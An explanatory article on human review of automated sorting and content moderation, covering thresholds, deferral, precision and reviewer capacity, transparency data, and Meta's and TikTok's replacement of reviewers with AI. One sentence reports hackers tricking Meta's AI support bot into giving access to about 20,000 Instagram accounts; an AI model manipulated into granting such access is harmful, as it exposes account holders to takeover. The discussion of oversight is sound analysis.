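# Human review of automated sorting at high volume: why organisations remove it, what is lost, and how software can keep it working

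## How automated sorting works, and how many people it takes to check it

Human review of automated sorting means having people check the decisions that software makes about large streams of items. The items may be social media posts, insurance claims, card payments, applications for benefits, or the steps that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) proposes to take. The software, called a sorting system, scores each item and assigns it to an outcome, such as remove, keep or send to a person.

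The division of labour between software and staff has shifted over two decades. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, recall that reviewers on internet forums in the 2000s monitored every exchange. This no longer happens on the largest platforms. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, write from inside Meta that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires a person, and that human effort has moved from deciding cases to measuring how well the software decides them. Whether that shift has gone too far depends partly on values and partly on how many items arrive, how many the software flags, and how many a person can read in a day.

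### The path of one item

Firms often apply simple rules before their machine-learning models, which then handle only what the rules leave undecided, according to Yan's (2023) survey of industry practice, *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection*. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, for example, blocks accounts that post faster than a human could. At Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, such rules classify about 15% of global traffic before any model runs.

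If no rule applies to the post, a model gives it a score that estimates how likely it is to break the platform's policy or how harmful posts of its kind tend to be. In the standard arrangement that Lykouris and Weng describe, the software removes a post that scores above an upper threshold, keeps one that scores below a lower threshold, and queues anything in between for a human reviewer. With thresholds of 0.95 and 0.40, for example, it immediately removes a post at 0.97, keeps one at 0.10 without human review, and queues one at 0.60. Passing an item to a person instead of deciding it automatically is called deferral. The software defers posts with middle scores because it is most likely to be wrong about them, so human review tends to help most there, though a score alone is an imperfect guide to which flagged items deserve a reviewer's time.

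Some systems need only one threshold. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two such cases. Posts that users have reported are often harmful, so the software removes the clear violations and moderators read the rest. Newly uploaded posts are mostly harmless, so the software lets the clearly harmless ones skip review and moderators read the rest. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) covers pipelines in which a large language model, rather than a purpose-built classifier, judges each post. The software likewise either accepts the model's judgement or escalates the post to a person, depending on whether a mistake or a human review would cost more.

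Deferring decisions to people takes time, and the public moderation log of the social network Bluesky lets outsiders estimate how much. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, analysed 10.6 million labels that Bluesky's default moderation service attached to posts in 2025. The median delay between post and label was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for rudeness. The log does not record whether software or a person made each decision, so Singh and colleagues infer from the delays which labels software applies alone and which depend more on people. While a post waits for review, it must be either visible or hidden, so the software's provisional choice can do harm or good until the review is done.

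### Where people enter

People can take part in this process at four points. They can approve every item before anything happens, as when an officer signs each refusal of a benefit. They can handle only the exceptions, reading the items that the software defers. They can hear appeals from people contesting a decision that has already taken effect. And they can audit a random sample of the items that the machine decided alone, checking those decisions afterwards. An escaped error is a wrong decision that takes effect because no check caught it. An appeal can undo an escaped error only if somebody complains. An audit mostly helps later items, by showing that a threshold or a model needs to change.

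Three common phrases loosely describe these kinds of review. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the usual definitions, in which a person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. By these definitions, prior approval is "in the loop", exception handling is "on the loop" and auditing is "over the loop", but appeals don't clearly fit any of the three. Other writers define the terms differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), following European Union wording from 2019, uses "in command" for a human with ultimate authority over the system, and "in the loop" for any active involvement in which people guide or correct outputs in real time.

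Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a causal test for whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. If the system can't produce a decision unless the person acts, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the system would decide anyway but the person could stop or change the decision, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. A system that acts once a human approves differs in kind from one that acts unless a human vetoes in time, even if the same employee sits at the same screen. Correction from outside can happen live, after the fact, or in advance, by setting limits on what the system may do.

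The test distinguishes the four points of entry better than the phrases do, and it divides one of them in two. A fraud analyst is a gate if the payment stays frozen until the analyst rules. A moderator who reads deferred posts is a switch if each post stays up until someone takes it down. Auditing corrects the system after the fact, and choosing the thresholds corrects it in advance. Appeals fit slightly less well. The person hearing one overrides an individual decision, but only after it has taken effect, whereas Baum and Laux describe after-the-fact correction as aimed at the system's future behaviour. They also stress that even a person at the gate may lack the information or authority to use it.

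A random audit can estimate the overall error rate, but appeals cannot, because the people who appeal are not typical of everyone affected. Agarwal and colleagues show that successful appeals can still establish a minimum number of wrongful removals. In their illustration, a platform makes a million removals, promises an error rate of at most 3%, and reverses 47,000 removals on appeal. If every reversal is an admission of error, the error rate is at least 4.7%, however unrepresentative the appellants were. The platform has therefore broken its promise unless more than about 36% of the reversals were something other than an admission of error, such as a goodwill gesture or a response to new evidence.

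### A million items a day

Three measures describe how well a sorting system works on a given stream. Prevalence is the share of items that belong to the class the system is meant to flag. Recall is the share of those items that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the class.

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 items a day, of which 1% violate a rule. Its classifier correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless items. A person reviews every flagged item, so for now the software removes nothing by itself.

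| | Violates the rule | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 9,000 out of 28,800, or 31%. More than two flags in three are false alarms, although the classifier catches nine violations in ten and errs on only one harmless item in fifty. The cause is the ratio of harmless items to violations, which is 99 to 1. With N for the number of items, p for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate (the share of harmless items wrongly flagged), the general relations are:

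flags = N × [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

precision = p × r ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

When violations are rare, the second term dominates both. If prevalence falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the classifier still produces 20,880 flags a day, of which only 4% are real. Halving the false positive rate instead, with prevalence still at 1%, cuts the flags from 28,800 to 18,900. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which draws on work at Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) similarly note that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections false.

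Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the system classifies correctly, hides this. The classifier in the example is 97.9% accurate, but software that flagged nothing would be 99% accurate.

Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. Someone can measure precision by re-reading a sample of flagged items, but measuring recall requires finding violations among the items that the system passed. In the million-item example, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged items would contain about one violation. Singh and colleagues measured both precision and recall for Bluesky. They agreed with the service on 83.7% of 1,000 labelled posts. In 1,000 posts drawn at random, they judged 4.5 times as many harmful as the service had, which gives a recall of 0.222. The recall figure is rougher because it rests on fewer harmful posts and on the researchers' own reading of the policy.

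Dobi and colleagues deal with the rarity of violating content by sampling risky and widely seen items more heavily and then reweighting the results. They define prevalence as the share of views that went to violating content, because one post may reach millions of people and another nobody. A platform can therefore have many violating posts but low prevalence, or the reverse. The example instead defines prevalence as the share of items, because each item takes up a reviewer's time whether or not anyone has seen it.

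Review capacity is the number of items a staff can judge properly in a given time. At one minute per item, 28,800 flags take 480 hours. If each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing, the platform needs 80 reviewers. Reading all million items would take about 2,800. The classifier therefore reduces the work by a factor of 35, but it leaves 1,000 violations unflagged, so no one reviews them. Checking harmless items that were flagged takes the equivalent of 55 of the 80 reviewers.

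If the platform runs all week and each reviewer works five days in seven, it must employ 112 people to have 80 working each day. The one-minute review time is also an assumption. A short text may take less, while claim files that take five minutes each would raise the daily requirement to 400 reviewers.

According to figures cited by Lykouris and Weng, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023. At the example's pace, those reviewers could read 5.4 million posts a day, or roughly one in 370.

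### When volume passes capacity

Suppose the platform has enough reviewers, a little over 83, to read 30,000 flags a day. On an ordinary day they are busy 96% of the time. If volume then rises by 10%, with prevalence and the classifier unchanged, flags rise to 31,680 a day and the backlog grows by 1,680 a day. After 30 days, 50,400 flags are waiting, and a new flag read in order waits about 1.7 days. The backlog keeps growing until volume falls or something else changes.

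Fixed thresholds work poorly because volumes fluctuate. Lykouris and Weng point out that the same two thresholds can send reviewers too many items in a busy period and, in a quiet one, too few, so that items that would have benefited from a second look don't get one. *QUEST* (2021) describes a simulation of Facebook's review queues that the company's engineers used to choose thresholds, because the effective use of review capacity depended on where the thresholds were set in each market and queue. A threshold that appears to reflect only a judgement about harm may therefore also depend partly on how many reviewers were available.

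An organisation facing those 1,680 extra flags can hire about five more reviewers, for a staff of 88 a day. But the cost rises in step with volume, and ten times the original stream would need 800 reviewers a day. The organisation can also shorten each review. Cutting the time from a minute to 57 seconds absorbs the 10% rise, but if volume had doubled, each item would get only 31 seconds.

The organisation can raise the lower threshold so that the 1,680 lowest-scoring flags never reach the queue. If those flags were as likely as the average flag to be real violations, it would miss 525 violations a day. The actual loss should be smaller, because a useful score puts fewer violations at the bottom than at the top, but it would add to the 1,100 violations that the classifier already misses. Alternatively, the organisation can accept delay, which matters little for an old spam comment but a great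 deal for a threat or a frozen benefit payment.

Dropping review is the most drastic option. If the software removed everything it flagged at the higher volume, it would take down 21,780 harmless items a day. If its flags were ignored, 9,900 violations that it had caught would stay up. Few organisations would choose either, and they usually automate only the removal of the highest-scoring items. Suppose that, for the original million items, the software removes the 8,000 highest-scoring flags without review and is right about 95% of them. That leaves 20,800 flags, which need 58 reviewers instead of 80. But the software also makes 400 wrongful removals a day that no one sees unless the owner appeals. Only 1,400 of the remaining flags are real, so reviewers now find one violation in every fifteen items, down from nearly one in three.

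Finally, an organisation can limit what comes in, for example by capping how much each account may submit.

### How large the streams are, and what the counts measure

The largest public record of such decisions comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to explain each moderation decision to the affected user and file the explanation, called a statement of reasons, in a public database. On 2 September 2026, the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, filed by 367 active platforms. Of the decisions, 43% were fully automated. The total is equivalent to 21 million decisions a day, and rereading them all at one minute each would take about 58,700 reviewers.

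The total counts restrictions such as removals and blocked access. It excludes everything that a platform examined and left alone, so it cannot show how much material software sorts or how many violations the software misses. It also covers far more than social media. After the catch-all category of other breaches of a provider's terms, the most frequently reported violations concern unsafe or prohibited products and missing consumer information, which suggests that online marketplaces account for a large part of the total.

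Users published more than 42.2 billion videos on TikTok in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a report on the company's enforcement data. TikTok removed about 188.3 million of them, or 0.4%. Automated systems made 183,344,707 of those removals, or 97.4%, the highest share the company has recorded. Users uploaded about 464 million videos a day. If TikTok's classifiers performed like the one in the million-item example and people checked every flag, the company would need about 37,000 reviewers working each day.

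The 97.4% is a share of removals, not the share of violations that TikTok found, and it doesn't show how many videos a person reviewed and left up. TikTok also reinstated around 6.3 million videos after appeals, equal to 3.3% of the quarter's removals. By the reasoning of Agarwal and colleagues, the error rate for removals would be at least 3.3%, but only if the reinstated videos were removed in the same quarter and TikTok restored them because the original decisions were wrong.

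Software's share of removals has risen quickly. TikTok (2024) put it at over 80% in December 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, software made about 164 million of 189 million removals, or 87%, according to figures in The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*. The number of removals has barely changed since then, while uploads appear to have grown by more than half from roughly 27 billion in that quarter of 2025. This comparison is rough because the two "global" totals may not cover the same countries. *TikTok US shares second-quarter account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's American company published its own figures for the second quarter of 2026.

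Platforms also report inconsistent figures. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares what eight platforms filed in the EU database for the second half of 2025 with what they published in their own reports. The table shows how many millions of actions each platform took on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, and the two columns should match.

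| Platform | EU database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the number of actions in each platform's own report is within about 10% of the number in its database entries. TikTok's report has 90 million more actions than its database entries, and YouTube's two figures differ by a factor of more than 170.

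The records of automation are even less reliable. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their own documents but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. Pinterest marked 99% of its entries as partially automated while reporting very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X marked nearly all of its entries as not automated, although it had acted on the posts almost instantly. TikTok's figures are more consistent. It marked 91% of its database entries as fully automated, and Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, gives 93.8% as the share of violating content that TikTok acted on without human review in the same half-year.

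These discrepancies all make the database's 43% too low, but probably not by much. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest together filed about 406 million statements in the second half of 2025. If they filed as many in the 180 days to September 2026, and all those decisions were in fact fully automated, the overall share would rise from 43% to about 54%.

Readers should take similar care with the platforms' reports on the quality of their automated decisions. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52, which is possible only because violations are so rare. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for user content and 0.9996 for advertisements. Taken literally, the first figure means that YouTube's software misses more than 99% of the violations it looks for in user content, but with a gap that wide, it is more likely that YouTube counted the two streams differently.

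## The argument that volume makes human review impractical

Figures like these support a familiar argument for taking people out of automated sorting. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. More items arrive than any staff could review.
2. At that volume, people make more mistakes than the software does.
3. The mistakes that the software still makes are tolerable.
4. Nothing else of value goes when the reviewer goes.

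If all four hold, an organisation should remove human review.

The argument needs all of its premises. A staff that can't read a million items may still be able to read the 28,800 that a classifier flags, so high volume alone doesn't rule out review. If people make more mistakes than the software but the software also performs badly, the organisation may need to decide fewer cases, or decide them more slowly. A less accurate reviewer could still be worth keeping, for example because a person who loses a benefit deserves an explanation from someone with the power to change the decision. The conclusion also covers several kinds of review, and an organisation can stop approving items in advance while still hearing appeals and auditing a random sample.

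People seldom state the argument this fully. In *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale*, Tarleton Gillespie, a researcher at Microsoft who studies online platforms, describes a shorter version in which the size of Facebook and YouTube makes automation look desirable and even inevitable.

### Whether the volume is a given

If reviewing means reading everything, the first premise is true. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, reported acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. At a minute per account, checking the fourth-quarter accounts would occupy about 33,000 reviewers every day. The number also rose by 59% in three months, faster than any employer could hire and train reviewers.

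*The Scale Is Just Unfathomable* (Gillespie, 2018), an earlier essay, traces how moderation at Facebook grew. Harvard student volunteers handled complaints until the backlog reached the tens of thousands, and the company made its first permanent moderation hire in late 2005. By 2009, moderators made up 150 of its 850 employees, and it later outsourced most front-line review. Gillespie argues that growth changed the nature of the work as well as the amount. The moderator of a small forum knew the regulars and could debate a difficult case with them. A platform with a billion users has no single community whose standards could settle such a case, and its moderators see hundreds of nearly identical violations at once. A policy manager at Facebook told Gillespie that there is "no such thing as a true edge case", only cases that are more or less frequent.

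Gillespie treats this as a reason against automation, though it could also count in favour, since software is good at treating like cases alike. Gillespie argues that decisions about offence and meaning depend on context and on values that people keep disputing, so platforms should not automate them and perhaps cannot.

The essay also quotes Del Harvey, then head of trust and safety at Twitter, who calculated that if 99.999% of tweets posed no risk to anyone, the rest would still come to about 150,000 a month. But 14 people could read that many in a month at one minute each. The hard part is finding them among 15 billion tweets, so volume is a much better reason to automate the search than the decisions.

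The main objection to the first premise is that organisations partly choose their volume. User growth is the business plan of every major social media company, as an essay in the magazine Real Life observes, and the large platforms let people post without prior review. They also choose how much to enforce. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025, after Meta limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations. But the figure for the end of 2024 was unusually high. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives 436 million for the first quarter of 2024, so removals fell 16% over a full year.

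Gillespie (2023) takes the objection further in *The Fact of Content Moderation*, arguing that researchers who help platforms cope with their volume have already accepted the companies' definition of the problem and may overlook remedies that threaten the business model. One reply is that the platforms are already this large, and somebody has to deal with today's posts. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, the technology writer Heer (2026) accepts both the objection and the reply: Meta's own decisions made its platforms this large, and they could not be both widely known and small enough to manage. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that argued in 2020 that platforms' new automated moderation must be temporary, has since published *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

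### Capping what comes in

An organisation that accepts its present size can still limit future growth. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes capping inflow at review capacity in fields such as patent examination, litigation and peer review, where anyone may submit and mistakes have serious consequences. Naito defines the load on reviewers as V × L, where V is the number of submissions and L is the reviewer time each one needs. Review at the required depth is possible only while V × L does not exceed C, the reviewer time available.

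If the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, however much slack there was at the start. In the simplest case, where capacity stays constant at s times the initial load and the load grows at a yearly rate g, the number of years until that happens is:

t = ln(s) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Hiring raises s, but the time remaining grows only with the logarithm of s, while slower growth in the load shrinks the denominator. When the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff adds 2.6 years and permanently cutting the load by 95% adds 11.4. Lowering the growth rate from 30% to 15% nearly doubles whatever time remains.

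The result supports the first premise only where the load outgrows capacity. Naito also shows that if capacity grows by a fixed percentage too, the load overtakes it only if it grows faster. A platform funded by advertising usually earns more as people post more, so it could in principle hire reviewers at the same pace. For that company, "impractical" would mean that review takes a steady share of revenue it would rather spend elsewhere. A patent office or a journal with volunteer referees has a harder problem, because more submissions don't bring it more examiners or referees.

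Naito's scheme decides whether to admit a submission without anyone judging its content. A score based on countable features, such as pages, patent claims and cited references, estimates how much reviewer time each submission will take. Once the estimated total reaches the cap, further submissions must go by another route, such as a waiting period tied to the submitter's identity. Naito presents the cap as a way to gain time. In simulations with assumed growth rates, it postponed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, but if its effect faded within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most runs.

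The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, has tried simpler limits. In 2025, as Naito recounts, its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review elsewhere. The section said it was receiving too many, mainly because authors were writing them with language models. In 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month.

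Total submissions can keep rising under a limit per submitter, because new people can start submitting and a researcher who posts one paper a month can post more until they reach the limit. Naito, however, counts such limits among the measures that slow the growth of the load rather than making a one-time cut.

Caps also suit some streams better than others. Naito answers the objection that they restrict access by arguing that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing. This is reasonable for a patent application, but much less so for a housing benefit claim, where the delay itself harms the claimant. Nor can a bank tell its customers to make fewer payments. Organisations like these have to take their volume as given, so for them the argument depends on its remaining premises.

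### Meta's replacement of reviewers in 2026

Meta offers the fullest recent evidence on whether people make more mistakes than software, and its position has changed quickly. In January 2025 its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that automatically scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes", and the company narrowed its automated searches to serious matters such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. By its report for the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER, Meta was also using large language models to remove posts from review queues when it was sure they broke no rule.

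In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists the consulting firm Accenture among those vendors. Meta reported that in early tests the new systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their login details, none of which any review team had caught. The systems also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%, and views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. In one case, the software prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password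 and edits to the profile, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer.

Meta chose these examples, and most of them suit software unusually well because they involve combining many small signals quickly. The falls in user reports and advertisement views are changes in outcomes, not comparisons with reviewers. The prevented takeover may reflect what reviewers see on their screens as much as how well they judge, since someone who could see all three changes together might also have spotted the threat.

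According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), each AI system must consistently outperform existing methods in all tests before it takes over, and Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. People would still make the most consequential decisions, such as final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts.

The Financial Times reported in June that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, which planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder summarises these findings in *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Both figures are shares of review requests, although the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies the 90% figure to staff. Contractors lose their work first because Meta does not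 renew their companies' contracts, as heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* explains. Employees told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast, that the models removed or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta disputed this.

Staff made similar complaints to the Guardian in November. Heer quotes the newspaper's report, in which they described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their members. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees said the software struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, and that it had become harder for users to get a mistake corrected. Meta replied that its new systems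 make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations. It attributed the figures to its "latest tests", but the same two numbers had appeared in the Financial Times report in June, so they probably don't reflect the months of rollout in between.

### Whether people err more than the software

Meta does not state a baseline for its figures, but an example shows roughly what they would mean. If human reviewers removed 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly, a system that found 10% more violations and made 13% fewer wrongful removals would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87. Precision would rise from 90% to 92%. That gain is worthwhile, but far smaller than the gain in the early results on sexual solicitation.

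A better average still doesn't show that the software should decide every case. Suppose that 1,000 decisions consist of 800 easy ones and 200 hard ones, with the following numbers of mistakes:

| Who decides | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide all | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Software decides all | 27 | 60 | 87 |
| Software decides easy cases, people decide hard ones | 27 | 40 | 67 |

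The software makes 13% fewer mistakes than people overall, but dividing the work between them produces 23% fewer than the software alone. Removing the reviewers would lose that improvement. Defenders of full automation can reply that the division works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are hard, and that the software might also be better than people at those cases. Testing either claim requires more data than a single average.

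The average also depends on how much time the reviewers had. Gillespie describes contract reviewers who spent seconds on each complaint, often saw the post without its context, and knew that their employers were measuring their speed. According to research that Naito cites, when a promotion cuts the hours patent examiners may spend on each application, they search less and grant more patents of doubtful validity. Some of what the second premise counts as human error therefore comes from hurrying people. Giving them more time costs money, but automation could free up that time. If software takes over half the review requests and the staff stays the same size, reviewers can spend twice as long on each remaining case. If the staff is also halved, they have no more time per case than before, although the remaining cases are probably harder.

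An average also doesn't show how well software works in each language. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but they may not be equally accurate in all of them. If people made mistakes at the same rate in every language, software could make 15% fewer mistakes than people on 95% of posts and 25% more on the 5% written in other languages, and still make 13% fewer overall. In that case, Meta's statistic and its employees' complaints would both be right.

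The employees' accounts are weaker evidence than a good test would be. They are few and anonymous, and some of the employees may fear for their own jobs. They also describe new software and smaller teams together, so we can't tell from their accounts which one caused the mistakes. But employees can see failures that don't show up in an average, and Meta has not published results by language that would settle the matter.

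Different reviewers tend to make different mistakes, while a fault in a program affects every similar item until someone notices it. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in the last quarter of 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of posts that Meta wrongly removed. An attacker who finds a weakness in software can also exploit it repeatedly. Hutchinson reports that hackers tricked Meta's AI support bot and gained access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. Tests on ordinary posts would not reveal either kind of failure. But engineers can fix a faulty program for everyone at once, while an employer cannot correct 15,000 reviewers at once.

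The second premise is stronger for some other tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with an AI coding agent in which a classifier caught most of the dangerous commands that human testers let through. Whether people err more than software depends on the task and on how the organisation arranges the review, so each organisation would have to show that the premise holds for its own cases.

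Meta relies on people to measure how often it removes posts correctly. They label samples of removed posts, sometimes with two labellers and a third to break ties, as the company's *Precision* (2025) sets out. Its language models also learned partly from reviewers' past decisions. If the most experienced reviewers' judgements serve as the answer key, software can score higher than ordinary reviewers but never higher than those experts. Such a test can justify moving experts from deciding cases to checking decisions, but not doing without them.

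### How many errors are tolerable

The third premise often rests on a very small percentage. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), people produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and less than 0.1% of it "was removed incorrectly". "Hundreds of billions" means at least 200 billion, so the 0.1% bound would allow 200 million wrongful removals in three months.

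The actual number was lower. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives the company's own estimates for the quarter as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. That is about 53 million in total, or more than 570,000 a day.

The percentage of content wrongly removed is small mainly because it is a share of all posts, including those nobody considered removing. A platform that deleted 0.09% of its posts at random would also have wrongly removed less than 0.1% of its content, though nearly every removal would be a mistake. The share of removals that are wrong is more informative. Meta reported that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was an error.

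Even that figure combines very different kinds of decision. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content involving violence and incitement. The company therefore estimates errors separately for each type of harm before adding them up. If a platform removed 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 10 million posts for incitement with 60% precision, its overall precision would still be 91%, even though four in ten of the posts removed for incitement had broken no rule. Those posts are more likely than spam to be political speech, and the people who posted them are more likely to care about their removal.

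The later figures are somewhat favourable to Meta. Precision did not fall as language models took over more of the work, and averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The company also credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. But Meta had said in March that it was starting to use AI to help measure how common violating content is, and that its next reports would reflect this. Part of the fall in nudity could therefore come from the new way of measuring rather than from better enforcement.

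Precision does not count the violations that the software misses. A company can make fewer wrongful removals simply by removing less. Social Media Today raised this objection when Meta announced its figures for the third quarter of 2025, pointing to a 20% drop in the bullying and harassment that Meta found before users reported it. A platform that halves its removals at constant precision also halves its wrongful removals.

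Defenders of automation can fairly reply to complaints about raw totals that every system makes mistakes, including human review. If reviewers would have made 53 million wrongful removals in a quarter, an automated system that made 13% fewer would prevent about 7 million. Anyone who calls the remaining 46 million intolerable has to explain why 53 million was acceptable when people were responsible.

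Naito replies that where single mistakes do severe or irreversible harm, the number of serious failures is what matters, and that this number rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. A platform whose uploads grow by half must cut its error rate by a third to keep the number of errors constant. This argument applies better to patents and medical research than to deleted holiday photographs. How tolerable an error is also depends on how easily it can be reversed. A wrongful removal that the owner can reverse within an hour is a nuisance, but one that takes down a shop's account for a month may ruin the business. Cutting staff can make the same error rate less tolerable because mistakes become harder to reverse.

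### Whether anything else goes with the reviewer

Organisations defend the fourth premise least, and Meta doesn't assert it. Meta said in its March announcement that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" and that people would stay in charge of the highest-risk decisions, including reports to law enforcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on difficult moderation cases, calls for independent oversight and regular audits whether people or software moderate.

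Gillespie argues in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* that even if platforms could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should". If a society has to keep arguing about what counts as offensive, enforcing a past answer more accurately doesn't replace that argument. A defender of automation can respond that a hurried contractor with a rulebook never took part in the argument either, and that people will still write the rules. This response is strong against review as platforms have actually practised it, but weaker where a reviewer can hear new facts, explain a refusal or notice that a rule no longer fits. Removing the reviewer may lose those contributions even if the error rate falls.

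### Reasons for removing review, and pressures to remove it

Organisations also have motives for cutting review that don't appear in the four premises. Some of these motives would justify the change to the people whose cases the software decides, while others only explain why it happens. Accuracy is clearly a justification where the evidence supports it. Speed and moderators' welfare are also justifications, although they justify less than they first appear to.

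Speed matters for threats and fraudulent advertisements, which do harm for as long as they stay up. On Bluesky, pornography labels typically arrived within seconds and rudeness labels after more than a week. The need for speed is a reason for software to act first. It can hide a post at once, and a person can confirm or reverse the decision the next day. Speed conflicts with human review only when the first action is irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting a file.

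The case for sparing moderators is strongest for graphic material. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years and is interviewed in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), lists terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse among the things moderators watch. The journalist Charles Arthur, whom Heer quotes, describes a dilemma in which critics disapprove when such work traumatises people, but complain about lost jobs and accountability when software does it instead. The dilemma is real, but it applies only to some review queues, and not to those for material such as advertisements for counterfeit shoes. Employers also decide how long moderators spend on disturbing material and what support they get, so some of the damage comes from working conditions that employers could change.

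TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. The company points out that software makes more than 97% of its removals, but by its own figures, people still made about 5 million removals in the second quarter of 2026. Ouazar says these are the posts that slip past the software.

Wages are the most obvious pressure. Meta's change should save it billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times report, and informants cited by heise online suggest that the company wants the money mainly to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denies this and says that its aim is better quality. According to RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors*, Reuters had reported in March that the company was planning to lay off 20% or more of its workforce, partly to offset the same investments. A spokesperson called that report speculative.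 Saving money can be a legitimate reason to automate, particularly for a public agency that could spend it on the people it serves. But to justify the change, the saving has to outweigh the harm from any additional mistakes, including harm to people outside the organisation.

Competition also pushes organisations to automate review, even where volume is modest. In 2025 Meta began to automate most of the risk assessments that employees had carried out before product changes. A company updates its products far less often than its users post, so volume can hardly have been the main cause. NPR's report, carried by WYSU (2025), cites a years-long effort to move faster against rivals such as TikTok and OpenAI. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, accepted that the process could be more efficient but warned that pushing automation too far would inevitably harm the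 quality of review, according to Fortune (2025).

A manager can count the items still waiting each evening, but needs a separate study to find out how many of the day's decisions were wrong. If the organisation rewards staff for meeting backlog targets, a reviewer who pauses over a difficult case looks unproductive, and software that empties the queue looks successful before anyone has checked its decisions.

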